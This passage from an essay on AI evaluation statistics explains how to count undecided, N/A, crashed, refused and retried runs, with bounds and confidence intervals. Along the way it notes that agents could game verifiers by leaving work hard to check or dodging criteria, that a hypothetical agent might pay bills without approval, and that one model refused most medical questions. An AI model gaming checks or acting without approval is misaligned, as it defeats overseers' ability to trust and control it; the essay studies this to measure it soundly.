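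Bousetouane removes such verdicts from the score but leaves them in the record under their own label. That seems better than the two approaches in the first section, keeping them or discarding them outright, because some of the 49 verdicts may have been right and a person can go back to them. Bousetouane works for the company that created the format and the software behind the example. Also, one agent's record can't show how often such panels invent quotations.

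### Crashes, timeouts and records that are too long

Sometimes the model and the test setup both contribute to a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding tasks, under six different settings for memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With no limits, only 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

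The model is responsible for some of these errors. In one task, some models installed a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. Anthropic also found that most tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway, so excluding them as infrastructure errors would make the model look better than it was.

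A crash should count against the model if the memory limit was part of the task and the model's choices made the run exceed it. If the system killed the run over a momentary spike that the model couldn't reasonably have avoided, the run is undecided. Anthropic advises guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting the kill threshold well above that amount, which makes the two cases easier to tell apart. With a ceiling of three times the specified amount, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, and the change in the success rate was within the noise.

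Timeouts raise the same problem. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect stops a run that reaches its time limit and scores whatever the model has produced, nearly always as incorrect. Feng and colleagues instead rerun any attempt that takes longer than 15 minutes to respond to a user message. Which approach is fairer depends on what used up the time. Inspect has a second time limit that excludes most of the time spent waiting for busy servers. If a run reaches that limit, the model was probably too slow, but if it reaches only the ordinary limit, the servers may have caused the delay.

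Even when the model caused a timeout, the timeout doesn't determine the result of every check. If Model A runs out of time before it pays a bill, it has failed to finish the job, but it has not paid without approval. If it pays without asking and then runs out of time, it has already failed the approval check.

A record can also be longer than the judge can read at once. If the task set a maximum length for a report and the model ignored it, the model is at fault. Otherwise the evaluators chose an unsuitable judge, and Braintrust advises checking this limit when selecting one. Cutting the record to fit is risky, because the judge may then give a confident verdict on incomplete evidence, as several did on the blank steps. Leaving out the longest runs may bias the results, because the model probably struggled in many of them. It is better to use a judge that can read more text, or to divide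 the record into parts without separating any payment from the messages that led up to it.

### When a retry is fair

Evaluators can rerun the judge on the same record or rerun the model being tested. Rerunning the judge is usually fair if its reply was unreadable or the connection failed. There is no verdict yet, so the evaluators can't be rejecting one they dislike.

A "can't decide" from the judge is a valid answer. It was the right one for the blank steps, and asking again until the judge returned a pass or a fail would have replaced it with a guess. Asking again only after a fail is worse, because it biases the results towards passing. If a judge passes a borderline record half the time, allowing one extra reading after a fail raises the record's chance of passing from 50% to 75%, and allowing two raises it to 87.5%.

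Running the model again produces a new run, which may go differently. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts, fails 30% and crashes in the other 10% because of something it did. If the evaluators rerun every crash until they get a verdict, they can expect a pass rate of 60/90, or 66.7%. They would get the same figure by dropping the crashes, so rerunning does not settle how to count them.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, retrying gives those inputs more attempts and so more chances to succeed. It recommends checking whether the retried samples have different results from the rest, and Inspect keeps the original errors. If the judge's server fails, the setting that retries samples after an error can repeat the whole sample, including the model's work, and so replace a good run because of a fault in the judge. It is better to score the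 saved record again.

Feng and colleagues rerun attempts that end in a timeout, a server error or an execution error, and keep exactly one usable attempt for each planned run. This can conflict with their rule that harm still counts even if the attempt ends in an error. If an agent leaks a secret and then times out, the retry rule would replace the attempt, but the rule on harm would keep it. The leak should count, because it happened before the timeout.

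A fair retry rule specifies in advance which errors trigger a retry and how many tries are allowed, and it never depends on whether the verdict was a pass or a fail. The rule for unreadable replies in *Frozen Judges* meets these conditions. But a retry rule could not help when one of the study's four judges, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 cases. The researchers based their main analysis on the 8,743 cases that the other three judges had all completed, and used Claude only in a separate comparison on matching cases. They acknowledge that this departed from their original plan. But the outage came before they had read Claude's verdicts, so they could not have dropped it from the main analysis because they disliked its results.

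## Should runs without a verdict count as passes, as failures or not at all?

Model A's evaluators have to decide what a percentage is for before they can calculate it from their counts. A manager considering letting Model A pay bills unsupervised wants to know how often it asks for approval when there is a bill to pay. An accountant budgeting for unapproved payments wants to know how many to expect in an ordinary month, when some jobs involve no bill. Both results could be called "the approval pass rate".

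The estimand is the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. To define it, evaluators must specify which jobs the number covers, what counts as success, and how to treat runs without a verdict. The manager's estimand is the probability that Model A asks for approval before paying, in jobs where a bill falls due. The 90 N/A runs are outside that definition, so leaving them out involves no guesswork. The 8 undecided runs are covered by it, and they need a separate rule because leaving them out amounts to guessing what happened in them.

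### Four counting rules

Let P stand for passes (78), F for fails (24), U for undecided runs (8) and N for N/A runs (90).

| Counting rule | Formula | Model A | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Passes over all runs | P / (P + F + U + N) | 78/200 = 39.0% | How many approval requests managers should be ready to handle |
| Passes over applicable runs | P / (P + F + U) | 78/110 = 70.9% | Whether to let the model pay bills on its own |
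| Decided-only pass rate | P / (P + F) | 78/102 = 76.5% | Whether the model's behavior needs work, when missing verdicts are few and accidental |
| Runs without a recorded failure | (P + U + N) / (P + F + U + N) | 176/200 = 88.0% | How many unapproved payments to budget for |

Dividing passes by all runs makes sense when every scenario is supposed to produce a pass, as in an exam where every question applies to every candidate. There are then no N/A cases, so dividing by applicable runs gives the same rate. When there are N/A cases, dividing by all runs counts them as failures, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. If the evaluators added 100 runs without a bill, Model A's rate would fall from 39.0% (78/200) to 26.0% (78/300), although its behavior would be the same.

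Dividing passes by applicable runs suits a company that needs proof of approval for its auditors, because a payment without clear approval is a problem for that company whatever the reason. Model A can't raise this rate by writing messages too vague to judge. But the evaluators' mistakes also lower the model's rate. If the judge's server had failed on 20 of the 30 runs that the judge passed, the rate would be 58/110, or 52.7%.

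The decided-only rate avoids that problem. If a server fails at random, the remaining runs are a fair sample of the applicable ones, and the decided-only rate is a good estimate of how the model behaves. Random failure is a little doubtful for Model A, since all 8 undecided runs come from the 50 that went to the judge. Code passed 80.0% of the runs it decided, and the judge passed 71.4%. If the undecided runs pass at the judge's rate, the overall rate is 76.1% instead of 76.5%.

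That difference is trivial, but the decided-only rate can also reward vague messages. If Model A had phrased its messages so vaguely that the judge could not decide any of the 12 runs it failed, its decided-only rate would rise to 78/90, or 86.7%, while passes over applicable runs would stay at 70.9%. Even if the vagueness isn't deliberate, selecting the version with the highest decided-only rate could favor it without anyone noticing.

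The share of runs without a failure is the only one of the four rules that counts N/A runs in the model's favor. This is right for an incident rate. The accountant should include jobs without a payment, which can't produce an unapproved one, just as accident rates include uneventful flights. But the rate is useful only if the scenarios resemble the company's real mix of work, and it is a poor measure of competence, because a model that never pays anything scores 100%. Adding 1,000 runs without a bill would raise Model A's figure to 1,176/1,200, or 98.0%.

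Undecided runs need more caution even here, because any of the 8 could contain an unapproved payment. Counting them as failures gives 168/200, the 84.0% from the first section. This is the share of runs that the evaluators have confirmed to be free of failures, while the 88.0% also includes the undecided runs.

### Applicability rate and decision coverage

Two more figures show how much the scenarios and the scorers contributed to the result. The applicability rate is the share of all runs that were applicable (110/200, or 55%). Decision coverage is the share of applicable runs that received a pass or a fail (102/110, or 92.7%).

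These figures connect three of the pass rates:

- Decided-only rate × decision coverage = passes over applicable runs: 76.5% × 92.7% = 70.9%.
- Passes over applicable runs × applicability rate = passes over all runs: 70.9% × 55% = 39.0%.

Readers can therefore calculate the other two pass rates from the decided-only rate and these two figures. A low applicability rate points to a problem with the scenarios, while low decision coverage points to a problem with the judge, the logs or the instructions. For Model A's judge alone, coverage is 42/50, or 84%. Overall coverage is higher because code decided every run it kept.

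### What the denominator did in eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how much choices like these matter. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total, using ten language models. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the scoring process from the documentation and from the released code, and noted where the two disagreed. They then changed one setting at a time where they could. They had to generate new answers to test a new prompt, but could test a new denominator by rescoring stored answers, so any change in the score was due entirely to the counting.

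In one task, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the matching entry in a standard list of weaknesses. The benchmark's code looks for an entry ID in each answer and leaves answers without one out of the denominator. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 1,000 questions, and the code found an ID in only two of the answers. Both were correct, so the model scores 100.0% under the benchmark's rule and 0.2% if all 1,000 questions are counted.

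Two cybersecurity models also had many unreadable answers on this task, and the choice of denominator reverses the order of the three:

| Model | Correct answers over readable answers | Correct answers over all questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B | 71.7% | 9.1% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 69.1% | 63.6% |

Across two of the benchmarks, the researchers list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two denominators give results more than five percentage points apart. In a third benchmark, which scores the severity of vulnerabilities, nine of the ten models gave some unreadable answers. Giving those answers the worst possible score, instead of dropping them, lowered the affected models' results by a median of 55.9 points.

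Gemma's score of 0.2% is a poor measure of what the model knows. Some of its answers were empty and others repeated the same number, which suggests a problem with the setup. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the process, including the chat format and the way answers were read, Gemma scored 70.9%. When 998 of 1,000 answers are unreadable, it makes sense to fix the test before debating whether those answers belong in the denominator.

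Keeping every question in the denominator can distort results just as badly. Another benchmark in the audit, SecEval, limits answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words). The service running GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring code treated the error messages as answers, found a few letters in them that matched correct answers, and gave the model 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. If the code had detected and excluded the errors, no answers would have been left to score, and somebody would probably have investigated.

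Like Inspect, the researchers count an empty or unreadable answer from the model as wrong and leave out any question on which the judge fails. The judge never failed in 486,620 calls, so only the rule for empty or unreadable answers affected their results. They list the denominator as one of four choices that a reasonable evaluator could make differently.

### Counting every missing answer as wrong

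*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions from Japan's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. It counts refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing results as wrong, so every model is scored out of the same 12,484 questions. The researchers argue that a licensing exam tests whether candidates answer correctly, and that a model should not be able to improve its score by skipping hard questions.

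But a server error is not evidence about a model's medical knowledge. Xun and colleagues do exclude 93 other questions because the health ministry withdrew them or never published a usable answer. Those are faults in the test, and the exclusion applies equally to every model, so no model can gain from it by not answering.

In the same benchmark, declining to answer is sometimes sensible. To test whether models use the pictures, the researchers ask each of the 2,579 illustrated questions again with the pictures removed. GPT-5 models sometimes reply that the figure is missing and give no answer, which counts as wrong. This scoring makes sense for measuring how many questions a model can get right without the pictures, but as a measure of good judgment it would penalize a model for admitting that it can't see what the question is about. The researchers therefore examine these refusals separately,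 by making the models guess.

### Refusals and the best score on a medical exam

Whether refusals count as failures or are left out can decide which model ranks first. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with three other models. On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions. It answered 79.7% of all the questions correctly, the lowest score of the four, but 96.6% of those it didn't refuse, the highest. On PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, it also went from last to first, with 65.0% of all questions correct and 81.3% of those it answered. The other three models refused almost nothing on either test, so their scores are nearly the same either way.

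The 79.7% is more useful for a clinic that wants its questions answered, and the 96.6% for somebody studying what the model knows, provided that the refused questions are not much harder than the rest. There is some evidence that they weren't, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 missed, counting refusals. But the refused questions do differ in subject, as 92.3% of them came from the part of the exam that covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones.

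The estimand also has to specify which product is being evaluated. Anthropic's documentation described a fallback in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the questions Fable 5 refuses. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of it in their tests, where the software reported Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals. In a product where the fallback worked, neither of Fable 5's scores would measure how often users got a correct answer.

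On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave one unreadable answer, which left six to score. The paper reports that the model's first diagnosis was right 0.36% of the time and describes this as accuracy on the six scored answers. That percentage is impossible with six answers, but it matches four correct out of 1,122. Four out of six would be 66.7%. The researchers had set out to separate refusals from errors, and even they evidently lost track of the denominator. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's diagnostic skill.

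With a reworded prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of the cases it had refused and put the right diagnosis first in 39.4% of them. The other models did so in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases, but with the original prompt and on the full set. The researchers warn that Fable 5 in effect selected its own 104 cases. Across all 1,115 cases it had originally refused, it put the right diagnosis first in only 3.7% with the new prompt.

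Reporting scores both with and without the unscored runs takes little space. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, excludes 38 of 7,952 results and explains each group. In 28 of them, the test supplied an outdated clause. Six were unreadable replies from two Claude models, and the other four were timeouts or a rejected request. If the unreadable replies in the main test counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5's score would fall from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%, so the choice hardly matters here. *AusClinBench* also leaves one model off its leaderboard because that model returned 67 empty replies out of 284, which somebody choosing a model would want to know.

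### Two denominators in one table

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats runs without a verdict differently depending on the measure. The benchmark uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A valid proof is of little use if the Lean statement doesn't mean what the mathematician intended, so models must judge whether the informal and formal statements in each of 197 pairs match. According to the reference labels, 110 pairs do not.

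Accuracy covers all 197 pairs, with a missing answer counted as wrong. Recall, the share of mismatches that the model finds, covers only pairs for which the model gave a usable answer. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, the two measures favor different prompts:

| Result for Gemma 4 E4B | Short prompt | Long, structured prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usable answers out of 197 | 188 | 42 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | 49.2% | 13.7% |
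| Recall over usable answers | 21.2% | 57.7% |
| Mismatches found out of 110 | 22 | 15 |

The last row follows from the published rates. The model found fewer mismatches with the long prompt because it gave no usable answer for most of the pairs, even though the prompt appears to make it almost three times as good at finding them. F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of reported mismatches that are real, also doubles, from 0.326 to 0.667. Qiu and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement on the full test and print the number of usable answers next to the scores.

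The same caution applies when researchers measure judges. *JudgeSense* leaves refusals out of its consistency score and reports the refusal rate separately. If refusals counted as a label, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Keeping the missing verdict visible

A run without a verdict can count as zero in the average and still be recorded differently from a wrong answer. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for defining benchmarks and the software that runs them. If an AI system returns output in the wrong form, or the call to it fails, the software stores an empty score with the reason and counts it as zero in the average. A wrong answer in the right form gets a stored score of zero, which lowers the average by the same amount.

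The documentation includes a sample result with 100 examples, of which 96 are valid, two have invalid output and two have execution errors. The benchmark score is 0.86. Because the empty scores are still in the record, a reader who prefers the decided-only rule can divide the same 86 points by 96 and get 0.896.

Here too, an outage at the company hosting the model lowers the score as much as a malformed answer does. But a faulty record in the test data stops the whole run, and the software reports no score. Daniel and colleagues also provide no N/A status. Every field needs a value in every example, so an author could include "not applicable" only as one of the permitted answers, and a system that gave it correctly would earn a pass.

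Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, treat N/A and undecided cases in opposite ways. In their system, Sauron, a language model searches an agent's records for evidence and must mark each criterion as met or unmet. If the evidence doesn't settle a criterion, or the search budget runs out, the criterion counts as unmet and gets a marker for missing evidence. But a formatting rule or other constraint counts as met if it had nothing to apply to. The example in the instructions is a rule that negative numbers must appear in parentheses, in a document with no negative numbers.

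If Model A's approval rule counted as such a constraint, this policy would produce the 84.0% figure again. The default for undecided cases is sensible because the researchers also have training in mind, where each verdict can become a reward. An agent rewarded for undecided criteria could learn to leave its work hard to check. If N/A counts as met, an agent could also earn the reward by avoiding the situation a criterion covers. Such avoidance is harmless when the criterion is about parentheses, but it could be a serious problem when the criterion is about payments.

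The marker lets evaluators count the undecided criteria later. N/A has no matching marker, although the evidence attached to each verdict should show that the rule had nothing to apply to.

Marking undecided criteria "unmet" by default can also work in the agent's favor. Some criteria in Sanayei and colleagues' scheme are penalties, which are met when the agent did something bad. If the evidence can't settle whether it did, the agent escapes the penalty. In an undecided run, Model A would get "unmet" for both "asked for approval before paying" and "paid without approval", but only the first would count against it. Evaluators need to specify whether an unknown result helps or hurts the model, and should check this separately for requirements and prohibitions.

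### How search engine researchers handled unjudged documents

Researchers who test search engines have argued over a similar problem for decades. Their tests consist of queries, a collection of documents, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody can read millions of documents for every query, so the assessors usually read only those that the participating search engines ranked near the top. A search engine tested later may return documents that nobody has judged. These are undecided rather than N/A, because each is either relevant or not.

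The traditional rule counts an unjudged document as irrelevant. Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees proposed an alternative called bpref in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004). It ignores unjudged documents and penalizes a search engine for each document known to be irrelevant that it ranks above a relevant one. If R is the number of documents known to be relevant, the original formula is:

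bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over the relevant documents returned, of (1 − irrelevant documents ranked above it / R)

The count includes only the first R irrelevant documents in the ranking. A third method, the condensed list, deletes the unjudged documents and applies an ordinary measure to the rest.

Suppose a query has two known relevant documents, and a search engine returns five results in this order: relevant, unjudged, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant. To calculate average precision, a standard measure, we take the share of results that are relevant from the top of the list down to each relevant document, then average those shares.

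| Treatment of the unjudged documents | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Count them as irrelevant | (1/1 + 2/5) / 2 | 0.70 |
| Use bpref | (1 + 1/2) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Delete them, then use average precision | (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 | 0.83 |

To compare bpref with the traditional measures, Buckley and Voorhees randomly removed judgments from existing test collections and checked how well each measure preserved the original ranking of the search engines. Bpref preserved it better as the judgments became sparse. In *Alternatives to Bpref* (2007), Tetsuya Sakai then found that ordinary measures applied to condensed lists did better still. This seemed to support leaving out whatever nobody had judged.

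But that advantage of condensed lists depended on how the judgments had gone missing, which was at random. Real gaps are seldom random. In *Comparing Metrics across TREC and NTCIR* (2008), Sakai instead removed some search engines from the group whose results the assessors had read, to mimic engines that arrived later. The traditional measures then underestimated the new engines, while the condensed lists overestimated them, usually by a larger amount.

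Model A could be in a similar position to a late search engine. If the evaluators based the judge's instructions on how older models ask for approval, a new model that asks differently may produce more undecided runs. Counting all of these as failures would probably make the new model look worse than it is, and dropping them could make it look better. For Model A, people can settle the matter by reading the 8 runs, which is far easier than reading a few million documents.

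## How far could missing verdicts and small numbers move the pass rate?

Model A's pass rate is uncertain for two reasons. Nobody has yet read the 8 undecided runs, which could be passes or fails. And 110 applicable runs are a small sample, so another 110 would give a somewhat different result even with a perfect judge. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) draws the same distinction in research on public policy. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but uncertainty from missing data can remain however large the sample. If Model A's evaluators did 2,000 runs instead of 200 and the judge behaved the same way, about 80 runs would be undecided instead of 8.

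### When verdicts are missing at random

The easiest assumption is that the missing verdicts resemble the ones we have. In the strong version, which statisticians call missing completely at random, every applicable run has the same chance of losing its verdict, for example because a server occasionally fails. In the weaker version, called missing at random, that chance depends only on facts the evaluators have recorded. Among runs with the same recorded facts, one that would have passed must be as likely to lose its verdict as one that would have failed.

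Model A's verdicts are probably not missing completely at random, since every undecided run had gone to the judge. They could still be missing at random if the judge was equally likely to leave a pass or a fail undecided. The overall rate would then be the 76.1% calculated earlier.

We can't confirm this from the recorded verdicts, because testing it would require the missing ones, but there are good reasons to doubt it. A message too vague to judge is probably less likely than a clear one to be a proper request for approval. Judges may also refuse sensitive material more often, and long or difficult runs are more likely to hit a limit.

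*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when to act on a request, when to ask a question and when to propose relaxing an impossible requirement. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B attempted 8,640 tasks, and 185 of its answers hit the length limit before they were complete. The rate was 0.03% for the smallest tasks, 1.22% for the medium ones and 5.17% for the largest. It was 5.3% for tasks about allocating objects and 0.2% for those about scheduling meetings.

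The pattern affects what we conclude about difficulty. The paper gives accuracy by size for half of the tasks. In that half, accuracy falls from 85.5% on medium tasks to 80.8% on large ones if cut-off answers count as failures. If they are excluded, the published counts imply a drop from 86.4% to only 85.4%. This smaller drop may understate the effect of size, since the large tasks whose answers were cut off were probably harder than the other large tasks.

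### The best and worst cases

The evaluators can avoid assuming anything about the missing verdicts by calculating the lowest and highest pass rates they allow. Let n be the number of applicable runs, p the number of passes and u the number of undecided runs. If x of the undecided runs were really passes, the pass rate is (p + x)/n. Since x can't be less than 0 or more than u, the rate must lie between these worst-case bounds:

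p/n and (p + u)/n

For Model A, the bounds are 78/110 (70.9%) and 86/110 (78.2%). The gap of 7.3 percentage points is u/n, the share of applicable runs without a verdict. The bounds assume that the verdicts we have are correct.

Every method of filling in the missing verdicts gives a result somewhere in this range:

| Assumption about the 8 undecided runs | Passes among them | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
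| All are fails | 0 | 70.9% |
| They pass as often as the runs the judge decided | 5.7 | 76.1% |
| They pass as often as all decided runs | 6.1 | 76.5% |
| All are passes | 8 | 78.2% |

Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. If we ignore sampling error for now, a company that requires 70% can accept Model A and one that requires 80% can reject it, whatever happened in the 8 runs. If the requirement is 75%, Model A meets it only if at least 5 of the 8 runs passed, so someone needs to read them.

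Economists call this approach partial identification, because the data and assumptions narrow the answer only to a range. Manski acknowledges that many researchers prefer a single number. Their preference is partly reasonable, since the 8 undecided runs are unlikely to have been all fails or all passes. But any narrower range needs an assumption about those runs, and Manski argues that people will often disagree about strong assumptions. It seems sensible to report the bounds first, then a best estimate with the assumption behind it.

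### Why the bounds don't work for N/A runs

The same method would give a meaningless answer for the 90 N/A runs because, unlike the undecided runs, they have no hidden pass or fail. If we treated them as missing verdicts too, the possible pass rate would range from 39.0% (78/200) to 88.0% (176/200).

The bounds should account for runs whose applicability is unknown. Suppose the accounts were missing for 10 of the 90 runs, and the evaluators couldn't tell whether a bill was due. In the worst case, all 10 were applicable and Model A failed them and the 8 undecided runs, which gives 78/120, or 65.0%. In the best case, all 10 were applicable and it passed them and the 8 undecided runs, which gives 96/120, or 80.0%.

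*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a system for testing agents on simulated business tasks such as refunds. Of 32 attempts, 30 ran to completion, of which 23 passed, 2 failed and 5 were unresolved. The pass rate is 23/30 (76.7%) if all the unresolved attempts count as fails and 28/30 (93.3%) if they all count as passes. Gao warns that this range is "neither a confidence interval nor a new estimator". It doesn't account for how the results would differ in another 30 attempts.

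Gao treats the range as a way of showing how many attempts were unresolved. It is not a set of possible true pass rates, because the task never defined a pass for those attempts. In each one, the agent asked for clarification, but the test withheld the trusted answer that would have determined what the agent should do, so better evidence would not reveal whether it passed. The range also leaves out the two attempts that broke off, both after an agent reused an identifier for a different request. Counting these as unresolved would widen the range to 71.9% to 93.8%.

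Another experiment by Gao does meet the conditions for true bounds. In 192 runs of customer-service agents handling returns, all the results were known: 187 successes and 5 failures, a pass rate of 97.4%. Gao then withheld the evidence for 96 of the runs, which left 92 known successes and 4 known failures. The bounds became 47.9% and 97.9%. They are 50 points wide, and the true rate is very near the top. We can learn very little about the agents from bounds this wide, which is a good reason to repair the logs.

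### When dropping incomplete cases goes out of bounds

Model A's decided-only rate of 76.5% lies between the bounds. A decided-only rate always does when each run has one verdict, but it can fall outside them when several verdicts make up one result.

Li and colleagues arranged their 8,640 tasks in 1,440 groups of six and also measured how often a model made all six decisions in a group correctly. The cut-off answers left 144 groups incomplete.

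| Result for GPT-OSS-120B | Missing answers count as wrong | Incomplete cases dropped | Missing answers count as right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single decisions | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| All six decisions in a group | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

The model's success rate on complete groups is 38.73%, which is higher than the best possible rate for all groups. It is higher because it leaves out the 144 incomplete groups, 120 of which had already failed. In those 120, the model had made a mistake in an answer it did complete, so the missing answers could not have changed the result.

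The same thing could happen if Model A had to pass several checks in each run. A run with one failed check and one undecided check has failed and should stay in the denominator as a fail. Only runs with no failed check and at least one undecided check are undecided.

Li and colleagues count cut-off answers as unsuccessful in their main scores. The upper bounds are useful for judging how well the model might have done with enough room to finish.

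### Trying other reasonable analyses

Evaluators can also repeat the analysis with different choices and see how much the conclusion changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48 alternative analyses. The benchmark asks 20 models to choose between two defensible actions in each of 224 scenarios, and scores them by how often they choose the option at one end of a cultural scale, such as religious versus secular values. The paper tests whether the models keep roughly the same ranking when the circumstances change, for instance when the model gives advice instead of acting itself. It measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they are identical and lower when they agree less.

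The alternative analyses differed in how they treated missing answers, a duplicated scenario and scenarios with fewer than five usable answers, and in whether they averaged the results scenario by scenario or pooled all the answers. For the comparison between roles on one of the two scales, W stayed between 0.716 and 0.741. Replacing missing answers with the most common answer to the same scenario changed W by at most 0.0051 in any comparison.

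This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on those choices, but the test of missing answers was mild because it assumed they would have looked like the others. It also filled in only 1,518 of the 2,658 missing answers in English, leaving 1,140. This matches the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30 = 1,140), so there was no common answer to copy. All 38 cases came from four models. Three of these models had no usable answer to 11 scenarios each, and the worst-case bounds on their overall scores would be about 5 points wide.

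### How much could chance matter?

Even if a person settled all 8 undecided runs, the pass rate would still depend on which runs happened to occur. The relevant sample size is 110, since the N/A runs don't show how often Model A asks for approval. Using 200 would make the confidence interval about a quarter too narrow.

The usual textbook interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed pass rate and n is the number of runs. It works badly when n is small or r is near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 9 runs out of 9, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though nine runs can't prove that the model will always pass. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warned in 2025 that such formulas understate the uncertainty in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

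A better choice is the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the expected chance variation from that true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 78 passes in 110 runs, the interval is 70.2% ± 8.4 points, or about 62% to 79%. This counts the undecided runs as fails. If they were all passes, the result would be 86 out of 110 and the interval would be about 70% to 85%. Combining the lower end of the first interval with the upper end of the second gives a range of 62% to 85%, which allows for both chance and the missing verdicts.

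Chance adds more uncertainty here than the missing verdicts do, but more runs would reverse that. With ten times as many runs and the same proportions, the combined range would be about 68% to 81%. The gap between the worst-case bounds would still be 7.3 points, which is more than half the width of that range. For Model A, reading the 8 runs with missing verdicts would take much less work than doing 1,800 more runs, and it would remove the whole gap.

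### No failures in nine runs

The number of applicable runs matters even more when a report says that a model never failed. Suppose the evaluators also check whether Model A refuses to send the company's bank details to strangers. They find no failures in 200 runs, but a stranger asked for the details in only 9 of them.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5% and solve for f:

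f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% limit because it gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the probabilities of the possible counts without an approximation.

| Applicable runs, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 9 | 28.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

The results are consistent with Model A giving away bank details up to 28% of the time, because a stranger asked for them in only 9 of the 200 runs. Somebody who assumed that all 200 runs tested the rule would put the limit at 1.5%. To bring the limit down to 5%, the evaluators would need 59 applicable runs, which means about 1,300 runs in total if strangers keep asking at the same rate. It would be better to write scenarios in which a stranger always asks.

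Missing verdicts add more uncertainty in such small samples. If one of the 9 runs had no verdict, it could be a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate for one failure in 9 is about 43%.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

All these intervals assume that the runs are independent, which they usually aren't. If Model A asks for approval once in a scenario where the manager is sitting at the next desk, it will probably do so again when the evaluators repeat that scenario. We therefore learn less from five runs of one scenario than from one run of each of five scenarios.

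The design effect measures how much this matters. If there are m runs of each scenario, it is:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same result. The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect.

In Rupawalla's banking test, the published interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 39.5% to 70.0%. A Wilson interval that treated the 200 attempts as independent would be less than half as wide, from 48% to 62%. The published interval implies a design effect of about 5, so the 200 attempts gave roughly as much information as 40 independent ones.

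In *GYROval*, repeating the scenarios added almost no information. Didenko and colleagues ran each one 30 or 50 times with randomness set as low as possible, and most models nearly always gave the same answer each time. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, but the median effective sample size was 227, about the number of scenarios. They follow Evan Miller's 2024 advice on error bars for AI evaluations by averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the uncertainty from those averages.

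For Model A, suppose that the 200 runs consist of 40 scenarios with five runs each and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a bill is due in every run of 22 scenarios and in no run of the other 18. This gives the 110 runs with a bill due and the 90 without. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 110 runs carry about as much information as 37 independent runs. The Wilson interval widens from 62%–79% to 55%–83%. Allowing for the undecided runs raises its upper end to 89%.

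When researchers have only a total, they can't measure how alike the repeated answers were. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates for sets of 670 answers to 52 prompts, without the individual judgments, and calculates the Wilson interval as if there were only 52 answers. For a rate near 50%, this increases the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to 13. The method is cautious because it assumes that repeating a prompt adds no information.

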